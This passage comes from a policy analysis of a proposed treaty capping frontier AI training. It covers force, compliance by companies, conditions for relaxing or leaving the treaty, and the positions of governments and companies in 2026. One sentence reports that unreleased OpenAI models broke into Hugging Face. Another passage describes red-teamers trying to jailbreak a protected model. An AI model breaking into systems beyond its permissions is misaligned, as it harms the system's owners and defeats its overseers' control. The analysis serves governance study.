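- a 60% chance that China would then delay the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these together gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would work. Delaney lists the lack of a clear line as one weakness, since a country could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. A treaty would draw that line by setting a compute limit, and its inspectors could show who had crossed it. The treaty could therefore strengthen deterrence without authorising anybody to attack.

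In response to the fear of escalation, Scher and colleagues say that force is a last resort, that it must stop once the threat has gone, and that their short deadlines should let members wait for a ruling before they act. Publishing the reasons for an attack would be better than leaving a rival to guess them. But the draft lets a member launch an air strike without anyone's consent, while a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council. The United States or China could also veto any criticism of its own attack. If drafters keep the article, they should at least require a member to request an inspection first, and allow an attack only if the host refuses. Even then, force would be a plausible threat mainly against weaker countries, not against the two most likely to build superintelligence.

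### When a government does not control its companies

A treaty binds governments, but private companies train most frontier models. The MIRI draft therefore requires each member to prevent prohibited training by anyone under its jurisdiction and to punish those who attempt it. If a company breaks the rules, the body has to find out whether its government ordered the breach, tolerated it or knew nothing about it.

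Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to tell these cases apart. A host government or cloud provider should usually notice a violation on its own territory or computers before an international inspector does. A government that promptly reported a company and stopped the training run would have kept its promise, while one that stayed silent would have to explain why.

Some governments will want to comply but fail. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might protect a local AI company in the same way. Sanctions against the whole country would then make little sense. The body could instead send inspectors and technical help, and suppliers could stop selling chips and computing time to the company. Belfield proposes that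 governments deny large concentrations of chips to any domestic developer that rejects oversight, and treaty members could apply the same rule across borders.

A government that is unwilling to act is harder to deal with than one that is unable to. The United States could hardly claim that it cannot control its AI companies, since two of Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 after a single government letter. If it chose to tolerate a violation, the other members would have to rely on the same sanctions, and face the same vetoes, as with any breach by a great power.

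Article XII would also endanger weaker governments by letting any member attack a private project on their territory. The United States has similarly claimed, in the context of terrorism, that it may strike armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, though many lawyers and governments dispute this. A treaty could offer a safer choice by letting a government that had lost control of a data centre ask the body for specialists to help its own police enter the site and switch off the chips.

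## When would the limits be relaxed, and how could a state leave?

A government might also want to escape the limits lawfully, either because it thinks AI has become safe enough to develop further or because it fears that a country outside the treaty will overtake it. Most proposals cover imposing limits in much more detail than ending them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is an exception. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute but that some weaker AI powers have not. In Finke's terms, the cap rises once members meet a "relaxation condition", and a "termination condition" ends the treaty permanently.

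### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for such conditions in arms control and environmental treaties. These treaties set a duration and a way for members to leave, but none contains a test of whether it has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice a member must give | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan |
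| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended without limit | Three months | North Korea, though many states dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after four years of membership | Nobody |
| New START, on nuclear arms (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Nobody, but it expired in 2026 |
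| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, or longer during a war | Nobody |

These treaties probably have no clause for relaxing their limits because nobody expected to want what they banned again. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, do not expect biological weapons to become safe enough to allow. Most proposals for an AI treaty treat the limits as a way to gain time, so their drafters need to include such a clause.

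### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** all members can tell whether it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep enough control, including a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

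Conditions for relaxing the limits that are easy to check are often poor measures of the risk. Anyone can check whether a given date has arrived, but its arrival is no evidence about the risk. "AI developers can now control their models" would be a far more accurate condition, but governments could argue for years about whether it had been met. If they appointed scientists to decide, they would give up some control over their own security.

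Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A less worried government would probably care most about its freedom to leave. Verifiability also seems too low in third place, because if two sides disagree about whether a condition has been met, one could resume training while the other still considers it illegal.

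| Possible condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One AI project run jointly by all members | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
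| Conditions that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

### What could count as safe enough?

**No condition at all** would suit people who think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. A treaty with no exit clause can still end if all its members agree. Otherwise, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The Convention also makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks might apply if a country outside the treaty got close to more advanced AI. But the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and drafters have been discussing this one for years.

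**A fixed term with a vote on renewal** is easy to verify, and its effect depends on what happens if members can't agree. New START allowed only one extension, so its limits lapsed in February 2026 when the United States and Russia had nothing to replace them. The NPT also had a fixed term, but its members could only choose whether to extend it for a set period or forever, and in 1995 they chose forever. An AI treaty could also limit the vote to how long the extension lasts, so that deadlock couldn't end the treaty.

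**Expert consensus** would leave the judgment to a council of scientists. Governments could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the treaty. They might then reject the estimate because they were more or less cautious than the scientists, or because they cared more about unemployment. Finke's alternative is to give the council a list of specific technical problems and ask only whether researchers have solved them. This leaves the politics to governments, but works only if they choose the right problems.

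**Progress in safety research** could supply that list. Finke describes three possible goals: a mathematical proof that a model meets stated safety requirements, a model that resists determined attempts to make it produce harmful output, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers. Finke does not claim that any one of these would be enough on its own.

The example for the second goal also shows how a condition could be met too easily. In an experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none found a way to make it answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits by mistake. The body should therefore repeat such tests with new attackers, and it should run them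 itself because companies would have billions of dollars at stake in passing.

An absence of serious incidents would be weaker evidence, because models built under the cap may be a poor guide to stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. According to Finke, Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require three things together: expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Requiring all three makes a premature end less likely, but it also lets any country whose cooperation the project needs keep the limits in place indefinitely.

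### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends imposing the compute cap for five years and using that time to set up an organisation that would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

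The plan resembles the ozone treaties but reverses their order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves much faster, and members work out later when to loosen them.

This is sensible, since nobody can yet write a good test for safe superintelligence. But it postpones the hardest question, and Finke's table does not grade the recommended option on accuracy or verifiability. The default also matters, because if an extension needed everyone's consent, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to end. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would help only if that government had no veto within the group.

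A fixed compute cap would also loosen over five years as training became more efficient. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run by then would match one that takes about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP today (6^5 is 7,776). Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, especially one that restricted research. Still, unless the body regularly lowered the cap, the limits would loosen a great deal before anyone had met a condition for relaxing them.

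### Is four months' notice the right length?

Finke chooses a notice period of four months, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but Finke uses the shorter period because Epoch AI's records include a frontier data centre that took only about four. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

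Efficiency gains could undermine this, depending on what the body does with the cap. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If the cap stays at that level, members' models keep improving, and an outsider still needs a large data centre to match the newest ones. If the body lowers the cap to hold capabilities steady, the outsider needs fewer chips each year. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would need about 890, which could go into an existing building with ordinary cooling. The construction time on which Finke bases the four months would then almost disappear. It would also disappear if the outsider could switch chips to training from a large data centre it already used for ordinary AI services. Finke accepts that faster construction would change the four-month figure, but a treaty with a fixed notice period could not adjust to it.

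*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that has paused. The rival starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a rival that begins catching up later does so faster. The table compares these times with two notice periods, assuming that the leader spots the rival immediately and gives notice the same day.

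| Months into the pause | Months the rival needs | Leader free after four months' notice | Leader free after 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 months before the rival catches up | As the rival catches up |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.6 months before | 3.4 months after |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.7 months before | 6.3 months after |
| 32 | 4.2 | 0.2 months before | 7.8 months after |

On these figures, four months' notice would be too long for most of the second half of Finke's five years. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the dates could be well off, but the time available shrinks in every version where the starting window is above zero.

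The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, mainly to protect the other members. A shorter period would protect the departing state but give the others less time to respond. If the United States could resume training a week after giving notice, China would have only that week. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still attack its AI projects afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Few governments would leave on those terms, and some might refuse to sign because of them.

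Drafters could instead set two waiting periods for withdrawal. A member could leave within weeks if the body's inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to overtaking it, and only after a year for any other reason. Better still, members could raise the cap together in response, so that nobody had to leave. A secret breach by another member is a separate problem, because international law already lets states suspend some obligations in response.

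### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution for its decision.

Many members have never accepted North Korea's withdrawal, and according to Finke the United Nations does not recognise it. The United States still counts the country as a violator of the treaty. But the dispute did not restore inspections or stop the bomb test of 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test even though North Korea said it had left the treaty. Leaving therefore did not protect it from punishment, but the sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

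The NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and nobody has clear authority to overrule that decision. An AI treaty could at least void a withdrawal notice that a member suspends, so that the member would have to restart the process to leave later. It could also require an immediate inspection when a member gives notice, and keep the member liable for breaches it committed before leaving. None of these rules would stop a determined government that already had the chips, which is why the MIRI draft targets the hardware.

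Scher and colleagues also mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and moving important data centres to third countries. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, develops the second idea. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. A country that left would therefore lose far more than it would under a notice period, but both governments would first have to put some of their most valuable equipment within reach of a rival's army.

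### An end date or a lasting ban?

A fixed end date makes the treaty easier to sign. A government that doubts the danger risks only a few years of lost progress, and one that is behind in AI does not have to accept that position forever. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A cap with no end date could keep China there if the United States entered the treaty with better models.

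The drawback of a fixed end date is that everyone can prepare for it. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons until the end of 1936. While it was in force, Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice that size. AI companies could similarly collect data, test methods on small models and buy chips before the limits ended. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The AI race could then resume at a much faster pace than before the limits.

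A known end date does help stabilise a pause, because cheating late gains little. In Gan's model, a rival that starts cheating 18 months into a two-year pause needs 7.1 months to catch up, but the leader resumes after six. Cheating in the middle of a five-year pause could gain much more. In the main example, governments would no longer find enough monitoring worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, still well short of five years.

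Supporters of a lasting prohibition argue that superintelligence will not become safe just because a set date has passed. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and would keep the halt in place until researchers had solved the main problems, potentially for decades. If the supporters are right about the danger, an automatic expiry would be reckless.

*AI 2040* expects even a well-run halt of this kind to collapse within a decade or so, perhaps into a more dangerous race. It prefers to use the time the treaty lasts to develop stronger AI slowly, with all research open to inspection. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040* gives its own deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. The instability of a halt is therefore a weak reason to prefer the slow-development plan, unless slow development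 makes AI much safer before the deal collapses. *AI 2040* acknowledges that the choice depends partly on whether it would.

Drafters could give parts of the treaty different lifespans. The duties to declare chips and admit inspectors could be permanent, while the cap could come up for renewal every few years under the NPT's rule, with members choosing the length of the extension. Members would need evidence that they had met the safety conditions before raising the cap, and they could raise it in small steps, pausing for testing after each. A government that wanted to race to develop more advanced AI could still withdraw, but it could not end the limits for everyone by refusing to vote.

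## Where do governments and AI companies stand?

Negotiations on a treaty covering catastrophic AI risk do not appear to have begun as of early December 2026. Interest is high. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 national statements mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Governments also signed two joint statements on frontier AI that autumn, but neither contains a compute cap, a right of inspection or a penalty. The strongest request in either is to "explore creating" an institution.

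### The United States

The United States has been the clearest opponent of a global body. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies.

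Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or creating new global structures to govern it (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his view even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

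The American government is willing to control frontier models, and in June it cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models with a single letter. But it objects to sharing that control, which rules out almost any design that lets other governments vote on an American training run. There is more room for a deal with one other country, or for an agreement among chip suppliers like the one Belfield proposes.

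### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that countries should soon form a global framework with broad consensus. He also wanted better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, closer alignment of national rules and technical standards, and a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). According to the Irish Times, China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

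Fu mainly objected to exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology. He was probably criticising American policy, but his objection would apply equally to a group of countries that sold advanced chips only to approved buyers. Xinhua's account does not cover inspections, compute limits or access to Chinese data centres, so China has endorsed a global framework without saying whether anyone could check its compliance.

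It has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

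SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as having a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. China's premier had proposed WAICO only a year before the signing, which is some evidence against the objection that treaty bodies always take too long. But its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and governments can agree on those aims much faster than on rules about who may enter a data centre.

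UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of a plan Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of an increasingly antagonistic race between the United States and China to set the world's rules for AI. On that reading, WAICO could make a single body harder to create, because its members would already have their own forum.

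### The September call for an institution

The strongest support for a new body comes from a group that Norway and Finland brought together. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the group's statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A twenty-first country had joined by the next day. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

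They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when models reach certain capability levels.

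The request for an institution involves several of the choices a treaty's drafters would face. It bases the trigger on what a model can do and does not mention compute. Crossing that threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let technical staff pause the training. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only giving national testers better tools. Garekar describes the statement as a call for binding international oversight, but the signatories did not use the word "binding" and asked only that countries explore the idea.

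Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. The Netherlands was the only one of the five places Belfield identifies as key suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines that had signed by then.

Singapore went a little further. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested both a UN framework convention and an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which manages global telecommunications. He cited both organisations for their work in setting common technical standards. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but it also publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which do not generally bind its members. Singapore has therefore left open whether the new institution would inspect anyone.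 Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text, which appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan signed it, although they had not joined the September call. The other governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

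The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised a need for clearer laws on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

The companies' most concrete promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering training and internal use matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been released, so a promise limited to public products would not have applied to them.

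In other respects the Paris text is weaker than the September call. Companies agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The text omits the September call's new institution, and the signatories instead promised to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee how companies apply them.

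That makes the Paris plan similar to the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, in which national institutes would do most of the work. But their treaty would oblige governments to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, and nobody in Paris accepted such a duty.

### What the companies asked for

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the Security Council in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both also wanted to prevent any one company or country from gaining too much power over AI, an aim that would be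 hard to reconcile with an exclusive project dominated by the United States.

OpenAI proposed an inspection agency like the IAEA in 2023, and in November 2026 its chief scientist suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. The Paris Declaration is the furthest both companies have gone in a joint text with governments, and it provides for neither an international inspectorate nor a limit on training.

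Companies have commercial reasons to like common standards, which would spare them from following dozens of national rules and would also bind their rivals, but their warnings could still be true. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies were saying they could not be left to prevent a disaster alone, and he agreed.

| Actor | Endorsed | Rejected | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
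| United States | A dialogue and incident channel with China | A pause and new global structures | Whether a deal with China could include limits |
| China | A global framework through the UN, with coordinated standards | Exclusive technology blocs | Inspections and compute limits |
| Signatories of the September call | Mandatory testing before release and shared incident reports | Nothing explicitly | An institution for standards and verification |
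| Singapore | Testing before deployment and common rules | A halt, because it is too late | A framework convention and a body with some IAEA functions |
| Britain | A single set of global standards | Nothing explicitly | Who would check compliance |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Common standards, independent evaluation and shutdown mechanisms | Concentration of power in one company or country | How far an international body could enforce the standards |

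### What the UN vote was about

On 25 November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, the draft would confirm the UN as a forum for discussing how civilian AI can help countries to develop. It also covers support for the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance. The vote did not concern a treaty, inspections or limits on frontier models, so it does not measure support for international control of AI.

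Russia introduced the draft. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment. The EU also thought the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

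The vote on the draft therefore doesn't show which countries support an international body. Norway was among the 57 that voted against the draft, two months after leading the September call for an institution. Mexico was among the 79 that voted for it, but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

The vote reveals two practical problems for a universal treaty. Governments that broadly agree on the subject can still divide over who sponsors a proposal and which forum handles it. Poor countries may also be unable to afford to take part. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate properly in the next global dialogue, and a treaty negotiation would last longer and cost more.

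### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents with China, the other leading AI power, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

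An incident channel is a modest step, but the only one both countries have accepted. It resembles the hotline Miotti proposes for a treaty, and neither side has to admit an inspector to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons nine years later. The hotline may have helped build some trust, but the limits also depended on satellites that let each side count the other's missile silos. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

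### Four ways to get a treaty

The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that, given the companies' warnings, international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed. Judging by the diplomacy of 2026, those efforts could proceed in four ways.

A universal treaty through the UN would suit China, Singapore and Türkiye best. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking in Barbados in late November, asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for AI risks within a year. A year might be enough to agree on principles. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, from February 1991 to May 1992, but left binding emission targets for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added targets for rich countries, but the United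 States never ratified it. An AI convention could easily follow the same pattern, with broad principles agreed by 2027 and inspections added much later or never.

A treaty might also struggle to win enough votes. By default, countries at a treaty conference adopt a text by two-thirds of those voting for or against. Russia's draft got only 58% by the same count, even though it would not have bound any country.

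The United States and China could instead write an agreement themselves and invite others to join, as the MIRI draft proposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee. Other countries negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later.

A bilateral agreement would also avoid part of the American objection, because it would not require a global institution at the start. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. The president could make an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor could abandon it more easily. The larger difficulty would be persuading other countries to accept terms they had not negotiated. Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful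 of companies", and China has encouraged developing countries to expect a say in how AI is governed.

A coalition could also start without either power. The countries behind the September call are the obvious candidates, and Norway, which helped lead it, is already working with others. On 12 November, Norway and Britain, which had not signed the call, agreed to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI and to seek more compatible international rules. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

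The usual precedent for a coalition is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Supporters finished it in 14 months, outside the UN's disarmament forum and without the United States, Russia or China. Many countries destroyed their stocks because of it, but the big military powers kept theirs. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines to defend their borders. All three signed the September call on AI. They might also leave an AI treaty if Russia or another rival stayed outside it and gained a military advantage.

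An AI coalition would have more influence over outsiders than the landmine campaigners did, because American companies want to sell to its members. Members could refuse to buy any model that had not passed agreed tests. They could also train inspectors and try out audits on their own developers, such as Canada's Cohere. They could not inspect training runs in the United States or China, though, so their safety would still depend on two governments outside the coalition.

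Finally, governments could begin by agreeing on common standards in the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. Britain will chair it in 2027. Miliband said that AI would be at the heart of its agenda, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement there. Britain hosted a similar effort in 2009, when G20 leaders meeting in London created the Financial Stability Board, which now draws up the list of the world's most important banks.

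The G20 has the right members, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could block anything that looked like a new global structure. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty or inspectors. Testing standards that every member adopts voluntarily at home are a more realistic goal for 2027 than an international inspectorate.

### Would any of them lead to inspections?

Sceptics can make a strong case that none of these approaches will lead to inspections of data centres. Britain, France, Japan and nine companies backed the Paris Declaration, but fewer governments signed it than the September call, and its commitments were vaguer. In September, leaders asked for mandatory testing and an institution that could enable verification. The November declaration dropped the institution and committed companies only to supporting outside testing where appropriate. Bringing in the United States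 and China would probably weaken the text again.

Signing has also required very little of governments so far. None of these statements obliges them to open any site to inspection, and most signatories have no frontier developer to inspect. Governments can go decades without agreeing to inspections, as they have under the Biological Weapons Convention.

But governments have changed their minds about inspections before. For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as a cover for spying. In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it agreed that a future chemical weapons treaty should include challenge inspections that no country could refuse. It also signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let American inspectors visit Soviet bases. Five years earlier, few people had expected either concession. Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that the Soviet economy could not afford, and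 negotiators already had a draft chemical weapons treaty to which they could add the inspection rules.

The American position could also change with a new president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 14 months after the deadline Guterres proposed.
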